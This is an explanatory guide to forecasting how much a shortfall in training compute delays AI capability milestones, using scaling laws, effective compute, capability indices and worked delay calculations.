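# How to Convert a Shortfall in Training Compute into a Delay of AI Capability Milestones

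## What the calculation answers and the ideas it uses

AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic make their models more capable partly by using more computation to train them. A developer that gets less computation than it expected should therefore reach any given level of capability later than it otherwise would. Forecasters' standard rough estimate of the delay is the number of factors of ten of computation the developer lost, divided by the number it still gains each year.

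Suppose credit tightens and a developer cannot borrow for a new data center, so it trains its next models with a tenth of the compute it had planned. The calculation estimates how many months this delays its first model that can do a month-long software project. The division is quick, but its result means little unless we know how ability depends on compute and exactly what counts as being able to do the project.

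### Compute and pretraining loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A chip that performs 10^15 FLOP per second performs 10^22 in about four months, and ten thousand such chips perform 10^26 in the same time. Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, stated in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP each, many of them far less. The statement appears in a Chinese news report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

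An order of magnitude (OOM) is a factor of ten. A developer that planned a training run of 10^26 FLOP but manages only 10^25 has lost one OOM. If it manages half the planned FLOP, it has lost about 0.3 OOMs, because the base-ten logarithm of 2 is about 0.30.

Most of what researchers know about the returns to compute concerns pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next (Raschka 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). A model that always gave the right token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

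A small difference in loss can accompany a large difference in capability. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of the company's models on one evaluation dataset. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to the summary in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These losses mean that the geometric mean of the probabilities assigned to the correct tokens was about 37% for GPT-3.5 and 40% for GPT-4. People who used both models will remember a much larger difference in capability.

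### In what sense ability rises with the logarithm of compute

With a fixed training method, loss falls with compute along a curve that researchers call a scaling law:

L = L0 + B·C^(-a)

Here L is the pretraining loss and C is the training compute. L0 is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, since no model can predict text perfectly. The constant B sets the size of the loss that compute can remove, and the small positive exponent a sets how quickly that part shrinks as compute grows. Researchers estimate L0, B and a by training models of different sizes and fitting the curve to the results.

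If a = 0.05, a value chosen only for illustration, each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the removable part, L − L0, by 10^(-0.05), or about 0.89. If the removable part starts at 0.50, three OOMs bring it to 0.446, 0.397 and 0.354. The steps of 0.054, 0.049 and 0.043 shrink slowly, so over an OOM or two each tenfold increase gives nearly the same improvement. This is what people mean when they say that ability rises with the logarithm of compute. It is also why the conversion measures losses in OOMs. Cutting compute from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP reduces ability about as much as cutting it from 10^25 to 10^24, though the first cut removes ten times as many operations.

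The statement also needs a second link, from loss to ability, and the evidence for that link is weaker. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted the average benchmark scores of many language models against how well each model compressed text, which is equivalent to how well it predicts text, and fitted a straight line. The line can't hold everywhere, because benchmark scores must stay between 0% and 100% and flatten near either end. The logarithmic rule is therefore an approximation for moderate changes in compute and for broad averages of ability, and single tasks can behave quite differently.

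### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Developers also find better methods and data that let them reach the same result with less training compute. This is called algorithmic progress, and forecasters state it as a factor per year. If a developer needs 10^25 FLOP this year to match a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP last year, its algorithmic progress was a factor of 3, or 0.48 OOMs. The word "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because better data count too. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of the public model recipes and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025, and traced more of the gain to the datasets than to the recipes.

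Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a fixed base year. In a 2023 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson gave the example that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. With 2020 as the base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP in 2025 would then count as 10^26 FLOP of effective compute. Because the two factors are multiplied, their gains in OOMs are added. A developer whose training compute grows by 0.5 OOMs in a year and whose algorithms improve by 0.4 OOMs gains 0.9 OOMs of effective compute.

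This method treats a better algorithm and a bigger computer as interchangeable, which Davidson acknowledged is a strong assumption. It implies that some amount of compute would have sufficed to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020, which nobody can test by experiment. Davidson's median guess for that amount was 10^36 FLOP, hundreds of billions of times the largest training run that the report mentions. For a loss of one OOM, a much weaker assumption is enough, because the interchangeability only has to hold between models that are fairly close together.

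Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* guesses that one OOM of effective compute adds slightly more than one standard deviation of human ability within a profession, along with some extra speed and cheaper copies. Part of the evidence is the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, which the post puts at 1 to 1.5 OOMs. GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher on the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and 0.5 higher on the reading and mathematics parts of the SAT. The post calls the estimate speculative and the error bars huge. If it is roughly right, a developer that loses an OOM and makes up none of it would have a noticeably weaker model, though one recognizably of the same kind.

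### Three yardsticks

Pretraining loss is the capability measure closest to compute. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. It leaves out the large gains that come afterwards, above all from reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Similarly, thezvi (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that, on OpenAI's own curve, pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while the finished models improved enormously.

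Loss also depends on the text used to measure it and on how a model splits text into tokens. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) describes OpenAI's published series, which covers 13 models on a single set of held-out data from the company's own codebase. Using the same data makes the series useful for comparing OpenAI's models with each other, but a loss of 0.8 in this series need not mean the same thing as a loss of 0.8 at another company.

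The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI, starts at the other end, with what finished models can do. Single benchmarks wear out, because good models soon score near 100% on them. The index joins many benchmarks into one scale, with a statistical method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, here with the letters changed to avoid a clash with compute:

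expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(-s(k − d)))

Here k is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is the slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as capability passes difficulty. When k equals d, the expected score is 50%. Epoch gives the example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% and one with an ECI of 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, the same two models should score 25% and 72%.

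Epoch set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the differences between models' scores are meaningful. The index is fitted only to benchmark results, not to compute or release dates, which is its most useful feature for this calculation. It lets a forecaster plot ECI against compute without having assumed how the two are related. The index has the same weaknesses as its benchmarks. For example, some developers tune their models to them.

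METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure of capability that a layperson can easily understand. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes with a stated success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, assembled 170 tasks, most of them in software. One of the shortest, picking out the shell script from four file names, took people seconds, and one of the longer ones, speeding up a program that tests trading strategies, took eight hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks, ran the models on them, and fitted the same S-shaped curve that Epoch uses, with the logarithm of human working time in place of an inferred difficulty. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. It was 2 seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes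 for o3, from 2025.

People misread these figures often enough that a METR researcher published a clarification (METR, 2026). A five-hour horizon does not mean that a model works alone for five hours; models usually finish much faster than people. The measurements are also rough. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. The estimates also depend on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming tasks to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November 2026. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot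 Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

The measures can be converted into each other only roughly. Epoch AI reports that when it launched its index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 would amount to four doublings, or a horizon 16 times as long.

### Milestones

A milestone is a stated level of ability whose arrival date someone wants to forecast. It must be more precise than "an AI that can do a month-long software project". One example is "a 50% time horizon of 167 working hours", which is the length of the working month that Kwa and colleagues use. The milestone must include the success rate because, in their data, the horizon at 80% success was four to six times shorter than at 50%. A model that had reached the milestone at 50% would therefore still need more than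 two doublings of its horizon to reach it at 80%.

Some abilities are hard to turn into milestones of this kind. According to Davidson's report, its framework can forecast when AI could readily automate 30% of research and development, but not when AI will be superhuman at persuasion. Effective compute may well drive both abilities, but the framework only has a scale that connects compute to the first.

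### Where the division comes from

Davidson studied a different question, the speed of AI "takeoff", meaning the number of years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. Davidson estimated the distance between these milestones, measured as how many more OOMs of effective compute the second requires than the first, and divided it by the average number of OOMs developers would add per year along the way. The slides for the work, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, set out three cases.

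| Case | Gap (OOMs) | Speed (OOMs a year) | Time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | about 3.5 | about 1.3 | about 3 |
| Aggressive | about 1 | about 2 | about 0.5 |
| Conservative | about 8 | about 0.5 | about 16 |

Davidson calculated the median speed by adding three sources of growth in effective compute. Over the preceding decade, effective compute in the largest training runs had grown by about 1 OOM a year: 0.5 from higher spending, 0.1 from cheaper computing and 0.4 from better algorithms. During takeoff, Davidson expected growth from spending to slow to 0.3, because budgets and the world's supply of chips are limited. He expected the other two to speed up to 0.2 and 0.8 as AI began to help with research, giving a total of 1.3 OOM a year. These figures date from 2023 and are included as part of the method's history.

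In the full report, the time needed to cross the gap depends heavily on the speed. A simple calculation that assumed no help from AI divided a gap of 4 OOMs by 0.5 OOMs a year and got eight years. For the same best-guess case, a simulation that let AI accelerate research gave about five years, and the median over many simulations with varied assumptions was about three. The 0.5 in the simple calculation is an average over the whole crossing. The speed began at about 0.7 OOMs a year and fell to about 0.4 once the largest training run could no longer use a growing share of the world's AI chips.

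To convert a compute shortfall into a delay, we use Davidson's division, but the numerator is the compute that the developer lost rather than the gap between two abilities. This numerator is much more certain. Davidson thought anything from 1 to 8 OOMs plausible for the gap, whereas a developer that trains with a tenth of its planned compute knows that it is one OOM short. The denominator, the speed, is still a forecast, and the shortfall itself may change it.

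## Stating the shortfall and applying the basic formula

Before dividing anything, a forecaster has to know what the developer lost and which plan the loss is measured against. News reports seldom make either clear. They mostly give sums of money, and the plans behind those sums change every few months.

### Naming the baseline path

The baseline path is the course that compute would have taken without the shortfall. The size of the shortfall depends on which baseline is chosen, as OpenAI's plans show. In February 2026 the company told investors that it aimed to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. A July presentation put the figure at about $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). If the company ends up spending $600 billion, it will have spent 30% less than the July plan, a shortfall of 0.15 OOMs, but will have no shortfall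 relative to the February plan.

Part of the difference may come from definitions. Stan notes that the February figure covered compute, while the July figure covered computing power and infrastructure. A forecaster who takes the baseline from one document and the actual path from another can easily mistake a change in definition for a shortfall.

The right baseline depends on the question. To correct a published forecast, the baseline should be the compute path assumed in that forecast, even if the developer has since announced something bigger. Estimating how much a credit squeeze delays AI requires the path the developer would have followed with easy credit, which may be well below the announced plan if that plan was never realistic.

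The baseline also has to give a value for each date, not just a five-year total. A developer could spend the same $600 billion mostly in the first two years or mostly in the last two, and the compute available in 2028 would be very different.

### From dollars to FLOP

The compute lost to a funding shortfall depends on how large the missing money is relative to the whole compute budget. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the target of a funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors cut their commitments (Dina 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). The round was only one source of funds for a compute budget that averages $171 billion a year in the July plan. If the missing $10 billion all came out of one such year, that year's compute budget would fall by 6%, or 0.03 OOMs. It might fall by less, since partners finance much of the construction.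 Applying the round's one-third cut directly to compute would overstate the loss as 0.18 OOMs.

Borrowing figures are an even less direct measure of compute. Worldwide AI debt issuance fell from $113 billion in June 2026 to $23 billion in September, according to *AI: The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026). New borrowing across all borrowers therefore fell by 0.69 OOMs in three months. This does not mean that anyone's compute fell by that much, because the chips bought with earlier loans are still running and the missing loans would have paid for data centers not yet built.

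The time between borrowing money and having working chips determines when the shortfall begins. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) puts this time at about half a year for a developer that buys chips, one to two years if it needs a new data center, and four to five years if the industry has to build a new chip factory. So a developer that fails in December 2026 to borrow money for a new data center still has its planned compute through most of 2027. Its shortfall starts around 2028, and a milestone it expected in mid-2027 isn't delayed.

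To turn dollars into FLOP, a forecaster needs to know how many FLOP a dollar buys. In a 2023 forecasting model, Epoch AI calculated this by multiplying a chip's speed by its service life in seconds and dividing by its price. With a price of $5,000 and the hardware of the time, the result was 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training run of 2023 cost $61 million, which would buy about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP at that rate. The service life depends on how fast chips improve, because owners replace old chips sooner when new ones are much better. Epoch AI assumed three years of service if chips get 30% faster each year, and twelve if they stop improving.

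Each of these inputs is uncertain. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) converted OpenAI's research spending since 2018 into FLOP and acknowledged that they had to guess which chips the company used, how fully it used them and what it paid for them.

Most of the uncertainty in the compute estimates cancels, because the shortfall is the logarithm of planned compute divided by actual compute. A forecaster who overestimates FLOP per dollar by a factor of two doubles both estimates but leaves their ratio unchanged. If the developer would have bought the same chips at the same prices on either path, and used the same share of them for training, the forecaster can calculate the shortfall from spending alone, without knowing how many FLOP a dollar buys. In that case, half the dollars means half the FLOP, which is a shortfall of 0.30 OOMs.

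What does not cancel is any difference between the two paths in price or use. Training compute is the product of three things:

training FLOP = dollars × FLOP per dollar × share used for training

The shortfall in OOMs is therefore the sum of the three separate shortfalls, and some of them can be negative.

Higher interest rates lower FLOP per dollar, because interest takes up part of the budget. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, pays 7% on most of its debt, but that buyers of its plain bonds now want 15% to 16%. On a five-year loan with equal yearly repayments, a rise from 7% to 15% cuts the amount a company can borrow for the same repayments by 18%, or only 0.09 OOMs. Being refused the loan would reduce the compute it can buy by much more.

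The share used for training can change by more than that. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of a company that uses 64% of its compute for research and development on capabilities, 19% for serving customers and most of the rest for safeguards, other research and idle capacity. In the slower scenario they propose, capabilities work gets 19%. The company then has 0.53 OOMs less compute for capabilities, even though it keeps all its chips. Labs can also raise the training share when money is short. In its analysis of lead times, Epoch AI expected that labs could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for one or two years after growth in their total compute slowed, by giving training a larger share.

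If a developer's budget halves, each dollar buys 18% less compute, and the developer raises the share of its compute used for training from 10% to 15%, it has 0.5 × 0.82 × 1.5 = 0.615 of the training compute it planned. This is a shortfall of 0.21 OOMs, compared with 0.30 OOMs from the halved budget alone. But raising the training share leaves less compute for other uses, and if experiments lose compute, algorithmic progress may suffer.

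Some reports give the shortfall in chips rather than dollars. Developers own several kinds, so Larsen and Dean suggest counting them in H100-equivalents, which weights each chip by how much work it does compared with Nvidia's H100. The number of FLOP is then the number of chips multiplied by their speed, the fraction of that speed that training achieves, and the length of the run. Epoch AI calculates that 100 H100s, each running for two months at 30% of 10^15 FLOP per second, perform around 10^23 FLOP. A developer that loses half its chips can still perform the planned number of FLOP by training for four months instead of two. The forecaster should then add two months to the date and not count a shortfall as well, because that would count the same loss twice.

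### Deriving the formula

The derivation assumes that a milestone requires a fixed amount of effective compute. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) makes the same assumption, as does Epoch AI's 2023 model, in which transformative AI arrives once the product of spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic efficiency exceeds a required amount.

Let E be the developer's effective compute in OOMs, and let M be the value of E that the milestone requires.

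1. On the baseline path, the developer reaches the milestone at date T. At that date, E equals M.
2. On the actual path, E at date T is lower. The difference is the shortfall, S, so E equals M − S.
3. The developer reaches the milestone on the actual path D years later, once E has risen by the missing S.

The third step is the general form of the rule:

growth of E on the actual path between T and T + D = S

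The delay is the time that growth needs to make up the shortfall. If effective compute grows at a steady g OOMs a year after date T, it grows by g × D in D years. Setting this equal to S gives the basic formula:

D = S / g

delay = shortfall at the milestone's baseline date ÷ growth after that date

When growth is uneven, a forecaster can add it up year by year. Suppose the shortfall at date T is 1 OOM, and effective compute then grows by 0.5 OOMs in the first year and 1.0 in the second. The first year makes up half the shortfall and the first six months of the second year make up the other half, so the delay is 1.5 years. Dividing the shortfall by the two-year average of 0.75 OOMs per year would give 1.33 years, which is too short because the average includes all of the fast second year and the developer catches up halfway through it.

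S is a shortfall of effective compute, while the previous steps measured a shortfall of training compute. The two are equal in OOMs as long as the developer has the same algorithms on both paths. If less compute also slows algorithmic progress, S is larger and g is smaller.

### A one-off cut

The running example is a developer whose training compute grows fivefold a year and whose algorithms improve threefold a year. These numbers are illustrative, and measured rates differ between sources and periods. A factor of five is 0.70 OOMs and a factor of three is 0.48, so effective compute grows by 1.18 OOMs, or fifteenfold, a year.

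Now the developer loses nine tenths of its training compute once, and its compute then grows fivefold a year as before. The shortfall stays at 1 OOM because compute grows at the same rate on the actual and baseline paths. The delay is 1 / 1.18 = 0.85 years, or about ten months, whether the developer was about to reach the milestone or expected to reach it three years later.

The developer also needs those ten months to get back to the effective compute of the last model it trained before the cut. Until then, any new model trained on the reduced compute will have less.

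If training compute stops growing after the cut, the delay also depends on how far away the milestone was. The baseline path keeps rising by 0.70 OOMs of training compute a year while the actual path stays flat, so a shortfall that starts at 1 OOM grows to 1 + 0.70 × T OOMs by the time a milestone T years away was due. Algorithms still contribute 0.48 OOMs a year, so the delay is (1 + 0.70 × T) / 0.48 years. For a milestone that the developer was just about to reach, T is close to zero and the delay is about 2.1 years.

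| Milestone due on the baseline path | Shortfall at that date if compute stays flat (OOMs) | Delay if compute stays flat (years) | Delay if compute growth resumes at once (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 1.00 | 2.10 | 0.85 |
| In 1 year | 1.70 | 3.56 | 0.85 |
| In 2 years | 2.40 | 5.03 | 0.85 |
| In 3 years | 3.10 | 6.49 | 0.85 |

Each additional year between the cut and the milestone's original date adds almost a year and a half of delay. For a milestone three years off, the cut itself causes only 2.1 of the 6.5 years of delay, and the lost growth causes the rest. A forecaster who hears that a developer "lost 90% of its compute" therefore still needs to ask how its compute will grow after the cut and when the milestone was due.

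### Slower growth

Financing trouble can also slow the growth of training compute without reducing the current amount. Suppose our developer's training compute grows twofold a year from now on instead of fivefold, while algorithms still improve threefold a year. Effective compute then grows by 0.30 + 0.48 = 0.78 OOMs a year.

If a milestone is 3 OOMs away, the developer reaches it in 3 / 1.18 = 2.55 years on the baseline path and in 3 / 0.78 = 3.86 years on the slower path. The delay is the difference, 1.3 years.

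The formula gives the same answer. The two paths separate by 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 OOMs a year, so after 2.55 years the shortfall is 1.015 OOMs. Dividing that by the remaining growth of 0.78 OOMs a year gives 1.3 years. The shortfall is almost the same size as in the one-off tenfold cut, but the delay is about 50% longer because the developer makes up the shortfall more slowly.

With a slowdown that starts now, the delay is a fixed fraction of the original wait. Writing g0 for the old growth and g1 for the new:

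D = T × (g0 / g1 − 1)

In the example g0 / g1 is 1.51, so every milestone takes 51% longer. A milestone six months away slips by about three months, and one six years away slips by about three years. If the slowdown starts later, the 51% applies only to the part of the wait that remains when it starts. For example, if it starts a year from now, the milestone that was 2.55 years away slips by 0.8 years instead of 1.3.

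Whitfill and colleagues found this pattern when they applied OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows around 2028, to METR's time horizon. Their forecast for a one-month horizon at 50% success moved from 2029 to 2033. At 80% success, which models reach later, the same horizon slipped by seven years. The 50% milestone slips less because more of the progress toward it happens while compute is still growing fast. The dates are not a guide to what will happen now, because OpenAI has replaced those projections with newer plans and the model assumes that algorithmic progress slows along with compute. But later milestones still slip further under any lasting slowdown.

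A delay in hardware is longer than the delay in capability it causes. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's stock of compute, then growing about 2.2-fold a year, was on course for a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but that lengthening lead times would delay the cluster until around 2035. The capabilities OpenAI could have trained on that cluster would be delayed by less than five years. In the running example, the developer would originally have increased its training compute by 1.78 OOMs by the time it reached the milestone. On the slower path, that increase takes 5.9 years, which is 3.4 years longer than on the original path. The milestone is only 1.3 years late, because better algorithms make up for some of the missing hardware.

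### Why the shape of the curve drops out

For a given shortfall and growth rate, the delay doesn't depend on the relationship between effective compute and ability. This is useful because, although the previous section described that relationship as roughly logarithmic, the evidence for the link from loss to ability is weak.

Suppose ability is a function F of effective compute, and more effective compute always gives more ability, even if only slightly. Then exactly one amount of effective compute, M, produces the milestone's level of ability. On each path, the developer reaches the milestone when its effective compute reaches M, and the delay is the time between those two dates. F determines M, but once M is known, the delay can be calculated without F.

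The same slowdown delays a milestone 3 OOMs away by 1.3 years on two very different capability curves. On the first curve, the developer's score on a test rises by 12 points with the first OOM, 8 with the second and 4 with the third, so the milestone is 24 points above the starting score. On the second, each OOM multiplies the time horizon by 2.8, so the milestone is a horizon 23 times as long as the starting one. In both cases, the baseline path reaches 3 OOMs after 2.55 years and the slower path after 3.86 years.

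Whitfill and colleagues use calculus to derive a related result. They show that, for any smooth F, the growth rate of the time horizon equals the slope of the curve times the sum of the growth rates of training compute and algorithms. If the slope is constant, it multiplies both the lost ground and the yearly gain, so it cancels when one is divided by the other.

The argument works only if ability depends on effective compute alone. If a model with a lot of hardware and old algorithms is good at different things from a model with the same effective compute but little hardware and new algorithms, the two paths do not share one F.

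The shape of the curve relating capability to compute matters again when a forecaster infers distance or growth from a capability score. Suppose a developer's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 15 points a year, and the milestone is 30 points away. With effective compute growing at 1.18 OOMs a year, a forecaster who assumes a straight line puts the milestone 2.35 OOMs away, due in two years. If training compute growth then falls from fivefold to twofold a year, the delay is 1.0 years. But if the curve bends so that the second 15 points take twice as many OOMs as the first, the milestone is 3.53 OOMs away and was due in three years, and the same slowdown delays it by 1.5 years.

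A one-off tenfold cut would still delay the milestone by 0.85 years in both cases, because the delay doesn't depend on how far away the milestone is. The forecaster would get this delay wrong only if they measured the loss in points too, and divided points lost on the steep part of the curve by points gained per year on the flat part.

The bend can make a large difference. Whitfill and colleagues estimated the slope from two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in training compute but share their algorithms. They took some time horizons from METR's tasks and inferred others from benchmark scores. A straight line on logarithmic axes had a slope of 0.454, which gives the factor of 2.8 per OOM. After they adjusted for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data, the line accounted for 95% of the variation within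 each combination of model family and benchmark, while a curve that flattens as compute grows accounted for 97%.

The two fits are hard to tell apart, and they come from only two families. Yet using the flattening curve in the forecast raised the delay of a one-week time horizon from two years to seven. Reaching that horizon requires more compute on the flattening curve, so the developer covers more of the distance at the slower rate. Anyone who reports a delay for a distant milestone under slower growth should say how they estimated the distance, because the formula can't correct an error in that estimate.

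### Common errors

Most mistakes with the formula come from pairing a shortfall with the wrong growth rate. In the slowdown example, dividing the shortfall of 1.015 OOMs by the old growth rate of 1.18 OOMs per year gives a delay of 0.86 years, but the correct delay is 1.3 years because the developer's compute no longer grows at the old rate. The old rate gives the right answer only when paired with the gap between the paths at the time the developer actually reaches the milestone. By then, after 3.86 years, the gap has widened to 1.53 OOMs, and 1.53 / 1.18 is again 1.3 years. This works because the gap at that point equals the baseline path's growth since it passed the milestone. The calculation is useful only as a check, since it requires already knowing the delayed date.

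Leaving out algorithmic progress overstates the delay. For the one-off cut, dividing by compute growth alone (0.70 OOMs per year) gives 1.43 years instead of 0.85. For the slowdown, dividing 1.015 OOMs by 0.30 OOMs per year gives 3.4 years, which is how late the hardware arrives.

Measuring the shortfall on the wrong date can make the estimated delay too short or too long. On the day growth slows, the developer still has all the compute it planned, so a forecaster who measures then finds no delay. A year later the shortfall is 0.40 OOMs, which would suggest a delay of six months. The estimate can be too long if the developer recovers. If it loses 1 OOM in 2027 but is back on its baseline path by 2029, with its algorithms unaffected, a milestone due in 2030 arrives on time, but a forecaster who measured in 2027 would have predicted a delay.

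Growth rates are also easy to misread because economists usually state them in natural logarithms. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, estimate algorithmic progress at 1.265 a year, which is a factor of about 3.5, or 0.55 OOMs. Reading 1.265 as OOMs would imply that algorithms improve eighteenfold a year, and would make every calculated delay much too short.

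## Estimating the growth that remains

In the running example, training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Both figures are close to what researchers estimated in 2024 and 2025. Several measurements from 2026 suggest faster progress, but researchers disagree about the cause. The cause matters because the divisor is the growth that a developer keeps after losing compute, so a past growth rate is a good guide only if whatever produced it continues after the cut.

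### Training compute

In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used for frontier training runs, the largest at the time, was growing four- to fivefold a year, or 0.60 to 0.70 OOMs. Outsiders have difficulty updating this figure because the leading developers rarely publish their models' training FLOP. When OpenAI released its loss record in November 2026, Raschka wished for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis.

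The few public numbers are inconclusive. The largest training run of 2023 used 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. If that figure grew 4.5 times a year, the largest run of 2026 would use about 2 × 10^27, yet most of the Claude models of 2026 took less than 10^26. A few much larger runs are still possible, but the frontier trend is a poor guide to the compute used for a typical release.

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would soon slow. Nobody knows how much a computer a thousand times larger would earn, so investors are unlikely to pay for one all at once. Epoch AI expects them to pay for a tenfold increase, wait to see how much revenue the resulting models earn, and then decide whether to pay for the next. Each step takes longer than the last because larger projects run into slower bottlenecks, such as building chip factories. Epoch AI's best guess is that each tenfold increase in compute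 adds about a year of lead time.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's stock of compute grew 2.2-fold a year, a rate at which a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. As a rough illustration, if the next tenfold increase takes one year longer than that, growth falls from 0.34 to 0.26 OOMs a year. If the one after it takes two years longer than the original 2.9, growth falls to 0.20. Epoch AI acknowledges that the effect could be about half as large as it estimates, and that builders can sometimes finish faster than usual. For example, Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus data center in 122 days.

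The 2.2-fold figure measures spending, which rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If each dollar also buys 30% more FLOP every year, the stock grows 2.9-fold a year in FLOP, or 0.46 OOMs. Training compute can then keep growing fivefold a year only if training's share of the stock grows 1.75-fold a year. A developer that starts at 20% would reach 61% after two years and would need more than 100% after three. For a milestone more than two or three years away, it is therefore safer to use the growth of the stock than the growth of the largest run.

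### Algorithmic progress

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, lists three estimates of the yearly factor. A 2024 Epoch AI paper by Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is a factor of 2.8 a year, or 0.45 OOMs. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a factor of about 3 from prices, after dividing out the falling price of hardware. They used only open models, to keep competition between sellers from distorting the result. In 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed about 4, or 0.60 OOMs. Whitfill and colleagues use 3.5, which is within this range.

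These figures agree well, but they describe whole models in which everything changed at once. Patel and Han varied the model recipe and the dataset separately. The recipes (architecture, optimizer and training settings) range from GPT-2's in 2019 to OLMo-2's in 2025. The datasets range from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which contains text that a trained classifier picked as useful from scrapes of the whole web. The training budgets went up to 10^19 FLOP.

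Patel and Han could not use loss to compare these models because the models were trained on different text, so they scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions. This made the results noisier, so they repeated runs with different random seeds. At 10^19 FLOP, the newer data gave a 12.0-fold gain in compute efficiency and the newer recipes gave a 3.7-fold gain. The two effects hardly depended on each other, since a statistical model that added a data effect and a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in scores.

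The gains multiply to a factor of 44 over six years, or only 1.9 a year (0.275 OOMs), well below the other estimates. The most likely reason is the small scale of the experiments. A budget of 10^19 FLOP is a ten-millionth of 10^26, and many inventions help only in large models. Patel and Han point out that much of the research behind the recipes made very large runs possible, by keeping training stable and fitting models into memory, and a small experiment does not measure that benefit.

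The data gain may shrink at scale. A small model benefits from carefully chosen text because it has little capacity, whereas a large one can absorb a lot of mediocre text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same text dozens of times, which works worse than training on more text of lower quality. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which the labs use widely, or anything that happens after pretraining. Their experiment is good evidence that data matters, but weak evidence about the yearly rate at a frontier lab.

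### Gains that depend on the size of the run

If an invention helps large runs more than small ones, a developer's measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on how fast its runs are growing. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with hypothetical numbers. Mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network, might reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and 4 at 10^25.

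Davidson guesses that labs measure their yearly algorithmic gain as follows. A company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 FLOP and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. It uses the scaling curve for its 2025 algorithms to calculate that they would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the 2026 model. The gain is 10^26 divided by 3 × 10^25, or a factor of 3.3.

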